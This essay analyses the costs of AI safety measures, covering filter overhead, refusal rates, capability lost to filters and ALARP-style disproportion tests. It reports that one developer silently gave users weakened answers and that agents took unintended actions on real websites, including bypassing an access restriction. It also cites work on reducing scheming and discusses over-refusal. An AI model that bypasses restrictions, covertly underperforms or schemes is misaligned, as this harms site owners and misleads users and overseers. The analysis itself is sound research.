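A filter that uses 23.7% more computing raises the cost of every answer, including answers to harmless questions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce that cost in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They first replaced the separate filters with a single one that reads the request and the answer together. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing. They then put a filter that needs less computing in front of it, which left the combined filter only about a tenth of conversations to check. Finally, they added "probes", which look for signs of harmful content in the calculations the model has already done to write its answer.

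| Design | Computing cost (earlier filters = 1) | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of filters | 1 | 19 |
| Single filter that reads both sides | 1.5 | 9 |
| Cheap filter first, expensive filter second | 0.28 | 9 |
| The same two stages with probes | Under 0.04 | 5 |

The final system is safer than the first and has much less overhead. The safety figures are less reliable than the overhead figures, because testers found only one serious weakness in the final system and two in the single filter, and they worked under different rules in different rounds. With so few weaknesses found, the final system's true rate of serious weaknesses could be several times higher than 5 per million.

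Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its classifiers add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of traffic to another model, they refused one in 2,000 harmless queries. Earlier classifiers, from 2025, had added about one refusal per 260 queries.

Improvements like this can change what the law would require under ALARP. In 2025, a company might have argued that 23.7% more computing was grossly disproportionate to the risk. It could hardly make the same argument once a better filter needed only 1% more. A company that had set its slack at 5% of computing would have rejected the first system and accepted the second, although the danger from chemical weapons was the same.

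Monitoring, like filtering, requires computing power. OpenAI monitors every external task in which its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools, looking for behaviour that conflicts with what the user or the company intended. It describes the computing required as "significant" but gives no figure, so nobody outside the company can compare it with the computing that filters require, or with the harm the monitoring prevents.

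### Functions withheld

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, so comparing them is a good test of how much capability filters remove. Anthropic found that Fable did about as well as Mythos on subjects where its filters did not trigger. Where they did, it scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that answered in its place.

The measured loss depends on how the tester counts these substitutions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Fable handed over to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, and scored whichever answer came back. Vals AI published one set of scores on that basis and another that counted every refusal as a failure. If Fable would get 90% of the diverted tasks right and Opus gets 70%, diverting 8% of tasks lowers the overall score by 1.6 points under the first method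 and 7.2 under the second. The first method better reflects what someone experiences when chatting on Anthropic's website, where the switch is automatic, while the second may suit a software company whose program receives an error instead.

An exercise in the system card gives some idea of what biologists lost. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a way to protect rice from an engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three non-specialist pairs beat all the specialist pairs. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

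The difference between 16 hours and 72.5 days overstates how much a biologist loses because of Fable's filters, since the biologist would still have had Opus 4.8. The exercise did not measure the relevant loss, which is the gap between Mythos and Opus. Six teams is also a small sample, and the figure for working without AI is only the graders' estimate.

The 85% cut in biology diversions in August mostly helped with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Anthropic still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The percentage of requests diverted is therefore a poor measure of the capability lost, because the remaining diversions, though perhaps few, included the requests for which biologists most needed a better model.

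Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that later changes could also reduce cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session for some users. Anthropic had probably already lost some business because of the filters. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions. OpenAI made a similar choice with Astra, initially planning to offer its most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers.

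Users cannot measure a loss of capability they do not know about. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it also limited the model's help with building advanced AI models, giving users deliberately weakened answers without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). After criticism, the company changed the system within days so that it openly diverted such requests to an Opus model. Outside testers of the first version could have mistaken the weakened answers for the limits of Fable's ability.

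### Studies that report several settings

Researchers can't tell from a single before-and-after comparison whether the last gain in safety was worth the lost capability, so they need to test several settings. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested four filters, alone and in combination, meant to block attacks before they reached a model. Half of the twelve arrangements were pointless, because another one stopped more attacks with no greater loss of usefulness. Four of the other six show how the loss of usefulness grows as the filters stop more attacks.

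| Filters used | Reduction in successful attacks | Loss of usefulness | Usefulness lost per extra point of attack reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small filter | 54.0% | 0.8% | 0.01 |
| Two filters | 82.3% | 7.0% | 0.22 |
| Three filters | 94.2% | 9.9% | 0.24 |
| All four | 95.4% | 11.5% | 1.33 |

Per point of harm reduction, the fourth filter reduces usefulness about ninety times as much as the first. The warehouse settings follow the same pattern. Someone who saw only the last row would learn that a 95% reduction lowers usefulness by 11.5%, but not that a reduction 1.2 points smaller would preserve 1.6 points of usefulness. The paper recommends different combinations for users with different priorities and leaves the choice of row to them.

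*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports several settings for a medical problem in which the treatment that is best on average can still be wrong for some patients. In its opening example, four patients can each have surgery or medication at two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the highest total outcome, 30, but does worse than medication in half the cases. Switching to medication at the second stage lowers the total to 29 and halves the rate of harm.

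The researchers then trained a policy to choose HIV treatments, using 60 months of records for 8,916 synthetic patients. They counted a patient as harmed if the chosen treatment worked less well for that patient than a standard one would have. They tried penalty weights of 3, 5 and 7.

| Policy | Average outcome | Rate of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment in the records | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| No penalty for harm | 6.06 | 26.8% |
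| Penalty weight 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Penalty weight 5 | 5.11 | 8.1% |
| Penalty weight 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

No one can observe how the same patient would respond to each treatment at the same time, so these figures depend on an assumption about how closely the two results would match. The researchers tried three such assumptions with each of the three weights. Across the nine combinations, the penalty reduced harm by 51% to 76% and lowered the average outcome by 6% to 19%. They call the outcomes "comparable", which understates a 19% loss in how well an HIV treatment works.

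Whether the penalty worsens the outcome depends on the baseline. With a weight of 3, the outcome is 12% worse than under the best policy that ignores harm, which is the comparison an engineer choosing between two new policies would make. A hospital replacing its old practice would compare the new policy with past treatment, and would see the outcome improve by 59% and harm fall by two-thirds.

Part of the loss may also come from imperfect training. At a weight of 3, the harm-averse policy scores 5.32 − 3 × 0.122 = 4.96 after the penalty, which is the score it was supposed to maximise. The policy that ignores harm scores higher, at 6.06 − 3 × 0.268 = 5.26. Either the estimates are inaccurate or the training missed a better policy, though the comparison ignores discounting of later months, which could also explain some of the gap. At a weight of 7, the harm-averse policy scores higher, by 4.64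 to 4.19. A measured loss can therefore include capability lost through flaws in the method, which a perfect method would avoid, as well as the capability that must be given up to reduce harm.

### How far the choice of test matters

The choice of test hardly matters for the latest weapons filters, which wrongly refuse one request in 2,000 and use 1% more computing. Those losses would fall within almost any tolerance. The filters would also pass under equal weighing if they prevented even a modest amount of serious harm, and a company would struggle to argue that the sacrifice was grossly disproportionate.

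The tests' results differ much more for Fable's biology filter at launch. Fable's filters as a whole fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, so a user who allowed a 15% capability loss across all sessions would accept them, but a biologist who applied the same limit to their own work would not. Weighing the lost research equally against the attacks prevented would require a value for each, and Anthropic has published neither.

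The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that the safety tax is small or that it is large. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers test language models, notes that studies of the tax measure different aspects of it. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that usefulness must fall. Percentages from different studies may not be comparable. For example, a 15-point fall in reasoning accuracy makes many answers wrong, while a 15% rise in computing makes answers more expensive to produce but no worse.

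The measurements of harm are weaker still. Researchers count blocked attacks on a test set or the share of answers that a grading program labels harmful, but neither directly measures injuries. Blocking 95% of attempts might prevent nearly all harm if attackers give up easily. If they persist, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tries fourteen times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Success on a test question may also bring an attacker no closer to a working weapon.

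Published figures on the drawbacks of safeguards go out of date quickly, usually because methods improve. The 2025 filter study's figure for added computing is now more than twenty times too high. Figures can also become too low as models become more capable. A broad filter on biology questions deprived users of little when the model was mediocre at biology, but of much more once the model could help a non-specialist outperform experts. Developers also produce many of the figures themselves and have an interest in showing that their safeguards are strong and barely reduce usefulness.

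### Measurements that would settle the matter

Better measurements could establish when the choice of test makes a difference. The most useful would be:

- **The same model at several settings.** A developer could run one model with its filters off and at four or five levels of sensitivity, and publish the blocked attacks and the lost usefulness at each. Sharma and colleagues already searched through many combinations of settings to find the one they used.
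- **Losses for each group of users.** Separate figures for chemists, doctors, programmers and speakers of less common languages would reveal losses that an average over all traffic hides.
- **The value of the lost answers.** Anthropic could give vetted biologists either Mythos or Fable at random, then compare how long their projects took and how good the results were. That would measure the gap between the two models directly, which the rice exercise did not.
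- **Harm closer to the real thing.** Testers could measure how far a filter reduces a novice's success at a long, harmless task that needs the same skills as a dangerous one. Combined with an estimate of how many people would attempt the dangerous task, this would give a rough figure for expected harm.
- **Repeated measurements.** A developer could repeat the tests whenever it changed the model or the filter, because a figure from last year's model may be wrong in either direction.

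Any large developer could measure the first three, and the third needs only some willing biologists and a few months. Expected harm is much harder to measure. For a rare catastrophe, even a developer that ran a careful trial would have to guess the number of attackers, and an error in that guess could easily outweigh all the precision gained in measuring how much capability the filter removes.

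## Whether the gross disproportion test can be applied to AI

In the warehouse example, applying the gross disproportion test takes only simple division, because task value and expected harm are already in pounds. Most AI systems lack such figures. Lawyers can also disagree about which losses count, and for the most capable systems nobody knows how likely the worst accidents are.

### Every test on the same table

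Successive steps down the warehouse table cost 50p, £2, £8 and £80 of task value per pound of harm avoided. A company that judges each step separately stops at B if it weighs costs and harms equally, at C if it uses a disproportion factor of 3, and at D if it uses a factor of 10.

A reinforcement-learning agent ends up at the same settings if it scores each one as the task value minus the harm multiplied by a penalty weight.

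| Setting | Score at weight 1 (£000) | Score at weight 3 (£000) | Score at weight 10 (£000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 700 | 0 |
| B | 920 | 800 | 380 |
| C | 900 | 820 | 540 |
| D | 830 | 770 | 560 |
| E | 672 | 616 | 420 |

B scores highest at a weight of 1, C at 3 and D at 10. At a weight of 3, moving from B to C loses £40,000 of task value but cuts the penalty by 3 × £20,000, or £60,000, so the score rises. Moving from C to D loses another £80,000 and cuts the penalty by only £30,000, so the score falls. A step raises the score exactly when the task value lost per pound of harm avoided is below the weight. An inspector makes the same comparison with a disproportion factor, so a penalty weight acts as a disproportion factor even if the engineer who chose it did not think of it that way.

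Setting a harm limit implicitly sets a disproportion factor. With a limit of £35,000, the fleet runs on D, as it would with any penalty weight between 8 and 80.

The implied factor becomes exact if the robots can switch between settings. Spending half their hours on C and half on D brings expected harm to exactly £35,000 and task value to £900,000. If the company loosened the limit by £1,000, the robots could spend 60% of their hours on C, and task value would rise by £8,000. The Lagrange multiplier, the price that a learning agent adjusts until it meets its limit, is therefore 8. C and D score the same at that price, so the agent also needs the limit to determine how to divide its hours. If the company tightened the limit to £29,000, the robots would divide their time between D and E, and the multiplier would be 80. This £6,000 reduction, which the company might consider small, would multiply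 its implied price of harm by ten.

Slack caps the capability loss instead, here at 5%, 10%, 15% or 30% of the £1,000,000 the fleet could earn at A.

| Rule | Number chosen | Setting | Penalty weights that give the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weighing | Factor of 1 | B | 0.5 to 2 |
| Gross disproportion, one step at a time | Factor of 3 | C | 2 to 8 |
| Gross disproportion, one step at a time | Factor of 10 | D | 8 to 80 |
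| Harm limit | £35,000 | D | 8 to 80 |
| Harm limit, with settings mixed | £35,000 | Half C, half D | 8, with the limit fixing the mix |
| Slack | 5% | B | 0.5 to 2 |
| Slack | 10% | C | 2 to 8 |
| Slack | 15% | D | 8 to 80 |
| Slack | 30% | E | Above 80 |
| Reduction as far as technically feasible | None | E | Above 80 |

The table gives a penalty weight for each amount of slack, but an agent with slack never compares what it gives up with the harm it prevents. With 30% slack, it gives up £160,000 to avoid £2,000 of harm, and it would give up the same amount to avoid £1. A harm limit of £28,000 would also force the fleet onto E, but then somebody would at least have decided that £30,000 of harm is too much.

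### What the match depends on

The factor and the penalty weight agree because each step in the table costs more per pound of harm avoided than the one before. Real safety measures don't always come in that order. Suppose the warehouse could install new lighting for £40,000 a year, which would prevent £5,000 of injuries. It could then add cameras that work only under the new lighting, which would cost another £10,000 and prevent a further £35,000 of injuries. A manager who applied a factor of 3 one step at a time would reject the lighting, at £8 per pound of harm avoided, and never consider the cameras. An agent with a penalty weight of 3 compares all the options at once and would choose both, because together they cost £1.25 per pound of harm avoided. No penalty weight would make it choose the lighting alone, though a harm limit could.

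HSE avoids this problem by comparing each option with the present situation, but its method then differs from the penalty weight in another way. If the robots now run on A, moving to C loses £60,000 and avoids £60,000 of harm. Even a factor of 1 would therefore require the move, although the company and its staff would together be no better off than at A. A factor of 3 would require a move from A to D, and a factor of 10 would require a move to E. In each case the fleet ends up one setting further down the table than an agent with the same penalty weight. If an engineer used a regulator's factor as a robot's penalty weight, the robot could be less careful than the regulator would require.

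The match also holds only if the factor is constant and all the harm is injuries. HSE wants the factor to rise with the risk. If half the harm avoided between B and C were damaged goods, HSE would subtract that £10,000 from the cost, leaving £30,000 to compare with £10,000 of injuries. The ratio would rise from 2 to 3, but an agent that multiplied both kinds of harm by the same weight would behave as before.

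### Whose loss counts as a sacrifice

The legal duty clearly applies to robots in a British warehouse. HSE explains in its statement on AI that the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 sets objectives without prescribing how to meet them, so it applies "regardless of the technology being used". A company whose use of AI affects health and safety at work must assess the risks, including threats to cyber security, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the law applies to AI.

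HSE says its role covers workplaces and the equipment used in them. It is much less clear how far the duty applies to a chatbot that a student uses at home. For such products, the gross disproportion test is currently more a model for a future rule than a description of the law.

Even where the duty applies, the test may leave out most of the capability loss, because HSE's checklist includes only the duty-holder's own costs. If a filter stops a chatbot from answering a medical student, the company can count a cancelled subscription but not the time the student loses. Suppose a filter prevents £2 million of harm a year, costs the company £1 million in computing and lost sales, and deprives users of help worth £9 million. The ratio of the company's costs to the harm prevented is 0.5, so it must install the filter. Including the users' losses would raise the ratio to 5, and the company could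 refuse if the disproportion factor were 3.

There is a precedent for counting lost capability. When the UK Ministry of Defence (2019) judges whether a risk is ALARP, it counts "loss of defence capability" against reducing the risk further. But the ministry uses the equipment it is responsible for, so if a safety measure made a warship slower, the ministry would have the slower ship. A company that sells an AI system's answers to the public does not bear its customers' loss when a safety measure makes those answers less useful.

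The company bears some of the users' loss, because people pay less for a chatbot that often refuses. But its revenue is a poor measure of that loss when the service is free, or when the benefit goes to someone else, such as the future patients of a researcher developing a drug. There is still one reason to keep the legal definition narrow. A company can document its lost sales, but it could put almost any figure on the value of answers its users never received, and inflating that figure would be the easiest way to make a safety measure look disproportionate.

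HSE's guidance also protects users indirectly. HSE accepts that it could not reject a design if the "very essence or ethos of the business" depended on it, though it expects such cases to be rare. The company would still have to make that design as safe as reasonably practicable. By the same reasoning, a regulator could not tell a company to remove virology from a model it sells to virologists, but it could ask the maker of a general chatbot to remove it, because the product would still work as a general chatbot.

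Britain's rail regulator, ORR, judges proportion for each activity that could cause harm. It rejects the argument that a measure is disproportionate because its total cost across all of a company's machines is high. If a sensor costs £2,000 per robot and prevents £1,000 of injuries, the cost is twice the benefit whether the company owns one robot or fifty. For a chatbot, ORR's approach would favour comparing the danger of biology questions with the usefulness lost on those questions, since averaging over all traffic would make the loss from almost any filter look small.

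### When caution causes harm

Safety measures can hurt people by making a system less useful. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, discuss robotaxis in San Francisco that stopped in the road when they met a situation they could not handle safely. Stopping reduced the risk of a crash but could block fire engines and ambulances. The city's emergency services reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the count later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of this interference had injured a person.

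The natural reply is to include this harm in the harm column. Suppose the warehouse supplies hospitals, and the robots are so slow under E that late medicines cause £5,000 of harm a year. Expected harm at E then rises from £28,000 to £33,000. E now has more expected harm and a lower task value than D, so it is off the frontier, and even someone who ignored cost would no longer choose it.

HSE's rules allow for some of this. When a measure moves a hazard from one group of people to another, HSE subtracts the added risk from the benefit. Its example is a ventilation system that draws fumes out of a workplace and releases them among the public. An AI medical assistant's refusal to answer any question about doses could be treated the same way. If the refusals prevented ten poisonings a year but led four patients to guess a dose and poison themselves, the net benefit would be six poisonings prevented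 a year. If twelve patients guessed wrong, the refusals would cause more poisonings than they prevented, and the company should not introduce them even if they cost nothing.

This reply has a gap, because for major hazards HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* counts the added risk only to the extent that the duty-holder controls it. The company controls whether its assistant refuses and whether it suggests calling a pharmacist, but not which website the patient reads next. A lawyer could add that the refusal leaves the patient no worse off than if the assistant had never existed. The harm might then count neither as a sacrifice, because the company does not bear it, nor as a transferred risk. This argument is weaker for the robotaxi company, because the road would have been clear without its car.

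Koopman and Widen think safety should not be judged by total harm alone. They imagine automated cars that halve road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. If 1,000 people used to die each year, including 200 pedestrians, 500 would now die, including 400 pedestrians. Many people would object even though expected harm had halved. Koopman and Widen would add separate constraints, for example that a car must leave the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on, whatever collision risk the software estimates. A company could still apply the gross disproportion test within those constraints, much as it does below a tolerability limit.

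### A calculation for X-rays of welds

The calculation is manageable where test data exist. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) carries it out for an AI model that looks for faults in X-rays of welded steel. The paper defines model risk as the expected harm from a model's wrong or misused outputs, and compares it with the risk of existing practice. A model that sometimes misses a crack may therefore still be worth using if human inspectors miss more.

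The model sorts welds into four groups: sound, cracked, porous (containing gas bubbles), and lacking penetration, where the weld metal does not go all the way through the joint. It classified 231 of 246 test images correctly. Nine of its 15 errors were dangerous because it passed a faulty weld as sound.

The model's 94% accuracy is not enough to decide whether to use it, because some errors cost far more than others. An inspector charges £350 to examine an image, and repairs cost between £500 and £3,000. A failure could cost about £50,000 if it is a leak, or several times that if it is a rupture. Di Francesco and colleagues considered three ways of working: an inspector examines every image, the model decides alone, or an inspector checks only the welds that the model classifies as cracked or lacking penetration. They assumed that inspectors never make mistakes, to make the comparison as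 hard as possible for the model.

| True state of the weld | Inspector only (£ per image) | Model only (£ per image) | Model, then inspector (£ per image) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 350 | 93 | 44 |
| Cracked | 1,350 | 3,156 | 3,441 |
| Porous | 850 | 2,424 | 2,283 |
| Lacking penetration | 3,350 | 4,502 | 4,825 |

The last row includes the cost of an error that the model never made. It recognised all 60 test welds that lacked penetration, but 60 successes don't prove that it will never miss one. The researchers' statistical method in effect adds one imaginary case of each possible answer to the results, which puts the model's chance of passing such a weld as sound at 1 in 64. With an average failure cost of about £97,500, that chance adds roughly £1,500 per weld. The company has a reason to test more welds, because doing so could reduce this figure.

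If the three faults are equally common, using the model and an inspector together is cheapest overall when more than about 84.5% of welds are sound. If 950 of a project's 1,000 welds were sound, this would cost about £217,000, compared with £425,000 for inspectors alone. If only 800 were sound, it would cost about £738,000, compared with £650,000 for inspectors alone.

These totals count a pound of inspection fees and a pound of accidents equally, but the gross disproportion test separates them. On the project with 950 sound welds, failures account for roughly £90,000 of the combined method's expected cost. Having inspectors check everything would avoid those failures but add about £300,000 in other costs, a ratio of a little over 3. If all the failure costs were harm to people, a company with a factor of 3 could just about justify using the model. With a factor of 10, it would have to pay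 for the inspectors, even though using the model would save £208,000 overall.

Di Francesco and colleagues also use equal weighing to decide when to stop testing the model. For 100 X-rays of welds that lack penetration, they calculate that perfect knowledge of the model's reliability would be worth up to £5,107, because the company might learn that another way of working was cheaper. For sound welds it would be worth nothing, since no test result was expected to change the choice. They consider the model risk ALARP once further testing costs more than it is worth. This implies a disproportion factor of 1, although HSE, where some of the researchers work, states in its own guide that ALARP is not a matter of balancing costs and benefits. If the whole £5,107 represented harm prevented, a factor of 3 could require the company to spend up to about £15,300 on testing.

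The method would work with any factor. It requires a list of possible errors, a test set that resembles real use, and a cost for each outcome. The company must repeat the calculation when the model or the welds change.

### Unknown probabilities and catastrophes

No set of 246 test cases exists for catastrophes caused by AI systems. Developers of the most capable models have instead become interested in safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. British industries such as nuclear power have used safety cases for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how AI researchers have adapted the idea.

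They point out that an ordinary risk assessment multiplies probability by severity. If a model had even a negligible chance of ending human civilisation, the severity "would appear to be infinite", and so would the risk. They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because the person responsible for the risk may decide to deploy the model once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

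That reply does not work if the severity is infinite. Any measure that made the catastrophe slightly less likely would have an infinite benefit, so no finite sacrifice could be disproportionate to it, and the developer would have to keep adding precautions until it switched the model off. The test needs a finite value for the harm, such as HSE's £2,264,000 for a fatal injury multiplied by eight billion people, ignoring future generations. With a disproportion factor of 10, a measure that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a billion would justify spending about £180 million, and one that lowered it by one in a million would justify about £180 billion. Two analysts could easily disagree about the probability by that factor of a thousand, and no experiment would show which was right.

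HSE's tolerability limit is no substitute, because it applies to each person's risk separately. If there were a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that everyone would die, the risk to each member of the public would be exactly at the limit.

Where a figure is missing, analysts often use categories instead. In *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI sorted the hazards of Codex, an early model that wrote computer code, into four levels of severity and five of probability, from "frequent" to "improbable". They rated the use of Codex to help build weapons systems as catastrophic but improbable, because the model could manage only small, tightly specified tasks. They recommended ALARP as a basis for choosing safeguards. Ranking hazards this way helps analysts decide which to address first, but it gives them no figure to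 weigh against the sacrifice a safeguard requires, so they can't determine when that sacrifice becomes disproportionate.

A company that doesn't know the probability of a disaster can still work out how little a safeguard would have to reduce it for the safeguard to be grossly disproportionate. Suppose a safeguard costs £10 million a year and guards against a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. Those deaths come to about £2.26 billion at HSE's value, or £22.6 billion with a factor of 10. The safeguard is therefore grossly disproportionate only if it lowers the yearly chance of the disaster by less than about 1 in 2,260. Under the 1974 Act, the company would have to show that the reduction was probably smaller than that. If it had no evidence, it would lose, as the Coal Board did in *Edwards*. The test can therefore be used for large but limited disasters, though it will require some safeguards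 that turn out to have been unnecessary.

The timing of the comparison also affects what counts as disproportionate. A developer can remove material about weapons from the training data fairly easily before training begins. Once the model exists, removing that material means training the model again, and the developer could argue that the expense is grossly disproportionate. Feakins and colleagues complain that most safety cases for AI concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, whereas engineers in other industries build the argument throughout a system's life. HSE accepts that adding a safety measure to an existing plant can cost more than designing it into a new one, but it also expects companies to consider risks over a project's whole life when they choose a design. An AI developer held to that standard would have to record which precautions it rejected before training,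 and why.

The record would also have to cover the residual risk. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Under the gross disproportion test, the developer could not stop there merely because the reduction was large. It would have to estimate what it would need to give up to reduce the rate further and explain why that was too much.

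### Too strict and too lax

In most workplaces, the company avoids this arithmetic by following relevant good practice, but little exists for AI. In 2023 ONR found "limited established relevant good practice" against which to judge AI in nuclear plants. Feakins and colleagues see the same gap for the most capable models, whose developers lack industry standards like those a carmaker uses to derive its detailed safety requirements.

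Koopman and Widen suggest that ALARP might be both too rigorous and too lax for new technology. It can be too rigorous because a company must keep reducing a risk that most people already find acceptable, as long as further reduction is practicable. A maker of self-driving cars that were already much safer than human drivers might still have to add sensors. It can be too lax because, with an immature technology, there may be no practicable way to make the risk acceptable. A company could then meet the standard and still put a dangerous car on the road.

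The first complaint is partly an objection to any duty to keep reducing risk that is already below an acceptable level. The disproportion factor limits that duty, and it is hard to see why the company should be free to leave out a sensor that prevents many deaths for little money. The second complaint is more serious, and the gross disproportion test cannot answer it alone. British regulators rely on tolerability limits to rule out the worst risks. Nobody has set such a limit for the chance that a chatbot helps someone make a weapon, so the laxity Koopman and Widen describe is real for that risk.

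Regulators have begun to fill the gap in good practice through trials. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators, including HSE, and nuclear companies examined two proposed uses of AI to interpret images. They found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with existing rules. ONR accepts that a new technology may increase uncertainty for a time, but the operator must keep the risk tolerable and ALARP throughout. The operator may need to add extra protection early in operation, until people understand how the system fails. Methods shown to work may then become good practice for others.

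The warehouse company could do the same. If it did not yet trust its injury estimates, it could start the robots on D and collect accident records for a year. HSE allows a company to relax its precautions when circumstances change, provided the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable. If the records matched the figures in the table, a company using a factor of 3 could argue for moving to C, because staying on D would cost £8 for each pound of harm avoided. If the records showed three times as many injuries, the ratio would fall to about 2.7 and the robots would have to stay on D.

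## Who should set the permitted loss

A warehouse company that argues for moving its robots from D to C is interpreting its own accident records, and it will earn more if the argument succeeds. Other people could use the same table, do the arithmetic correctly and reach different answers. Suppose all the harm consists of injuries, the company receives all the task value, and it bears 5% of the harm, the share HSE estimates an employer bears for a fatal accident. Moving from A to B would lose the company £20,000 and save it £2,000, so it would stay on A if it considered only its own accounts. Staff whose pay did not depend on the robots' speed would want E, which causes the fewest injuries. Someone who received all the task value and suffered all the harm would choose B.

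### Five candidates

| Candidate | Knows most about | Gains or loses | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the system works and what each safeguard does to it | Revenue, reputation and its lead over rivals | Its owners and customers, and regulators where a law applies |
| User | How much a delay or refusal matters to them | The system's performance, and any harm to themselves | Usually nobody, unless they injure someone |
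| Person harmed who is not a user | What the harm is like | Safety, with little or no share of the performance | Nobody |
| Regulator or minister | Accidents across a whole industry | Blame for a disaster, or credit for growth | Parliament, the courts and, for a minister, voters |
| Court | The evidence in one case | Nothing | Higher courts, and Parliament if it changes the law |

The developer knows the most about the system, but a larger permitted loss may reduce its revenue. Users know best how much a slower answer matters to them, but they may never see the harm to others. Non-users may give too little weight to the lost capability. A pedestrian has no reason to care how much time a stranger's car loses by slowing down for puddles, so if pedestrians alone set the permitted loss, cars might crawl along every wet street.

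Officials can share the pedestrian's bias, as in nuclear regulation, while a minister who wants a project built may lean the other way. A judge gains nothing from either result, but hears only the cases that somebody brings, usually after an accident. A verdict can compensate an injured worker and lead other companies to slow their robots, but it would come too late to help much if a chatbot had helped someone start an epidemic.

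### Proposing, approving and proving

Someone has to propose a number for the permitted loss, someone has to approve it, and someone has to show afterwards that it was right. One person can do all three tasks, but does not have to.

Under ALARP, the company proposes the permitted loss when it chooses its precautions and, if necessary, estimates the sacrifice and the risk. An inspector can reject the proposal, although in an ordinary warehouse the inspector may not look at it until something goes wrong. If the case reaches court, the company has to prove that it did enough. The company therefore has a lot of freedom at the start, but it knows it may have to defend its choice to people who gain nothing from the robots' speed.

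A tolerance set in code combines the first two tasks and leaves out the third. When an engineer gives the box-pushing robot a slack of 15%, the program accepts it, just as it would accept 1% or 90%. After an accident, the robot's log may show that it never exceeded its slack. That is good evidence that the software worked, but it doesn't show whether 15% was a sensible figure.

A company could add the missing steps without changing the algorithm. The engineer could write down why they chose 15% and how much harm they expected. Somebody outside the project could then approve the figure or send it back, and after six months the company could compare the expected harm with the actual accidents. This would be excessive for a household robot, since its owner would gain nothing by asking permission to let it move faster across a cheap rug. The case for giving these tasks to different people gets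 stronger as more of the harm falls on others.

### What users will accept

In 2021 Saisubramanian, Roberts and Zilberstein surveyed people about a robot vacuum and a self-driving car, and obtained 183 valid responses for each. Respondents accepted mild side effects and were generally willing to accept somewhat worse performance, which suggests that developers who worry about capability loss may worry about it more than their customers do.

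With 183 responses, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, even if the respondents are a random sample. That is precise enough to tell whether most people will give up some performance. It is much less help to an engineer choosing between a slack of 5% and one of 15%, because "somewhat worse" doesn't specify an amount. People may also be more patient with an imagined delay than when a real car makes them late for work.

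A related study, *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping* (2021), recruited 500 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and invited 300 of them to take the main survey, which asked about a self-driving car that drove fast over potholes or braked sharply at stop signs. Of the respondents, 87.77% said they would tolerate the milder side effects. The researchers invited only people over 30, expecting them to answer more honestly, so the figure leaves out younger adults.

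The figure also concerns harm to the respondents themselves. The passengers feel the bumps and jolts, and they also arrive sooner if the car doesn't slow down. Like the owner of the rug, they can trade comfort for an earlier arrival without wronging anyone. The study covered only side effects that were not critical to safety, so it can't show how much injury anyone would accept.

### People who never chose the product

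Users' answers are a poor guide to harm to bystanders, who are harmed but don't benefit from the system's performance. If a self-driving car splashes ten pedestrians while carrying one passenger, a survey of passengers leaves out ten of the eleven people affected, and surveying more passengers wouldn't fix this. The passenger can also sell the car or change its settings, while the pedestrians can only avoid the road.

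The same event may also harm bystanders more than users. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments, asked separately about robots that participants had used and robots they had only come across. For robot vacuums, it asked users how they started, kept track of and stopped the machine, and asked bystanders where they met it, what it was doing and what difficulties or concerns they had. A blind visitor may not know where the vacuum is or how to turn it off, as its owner usually does, and could trip over a machine that the owner considers a mild nuisance.

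Somebody has to represent pedestrians when the limit is set, and the car's owner has no particular reason to do it. That doesn't mean pedestrians should set the limit alone. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so a rule that ignored passengers would serve them badly too.

### Anthropic's decisions in late 2026

Anthropic made several decisions in the autumn of 2026 that reduced what it could do or sell. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites. In one group of cases, it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and in another it bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. US government agencies ran some of the sites. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

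Anthropic nevertheless turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures, according to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026). This meant giving up some knowledge, among other things, because a test without the live internet reveals less about how a model behaves on it. The decision mainly benefited the owners of the websites, who were bystanders to the tests. Anthropic decided how serious the harm was and how much testing to give up, though it notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

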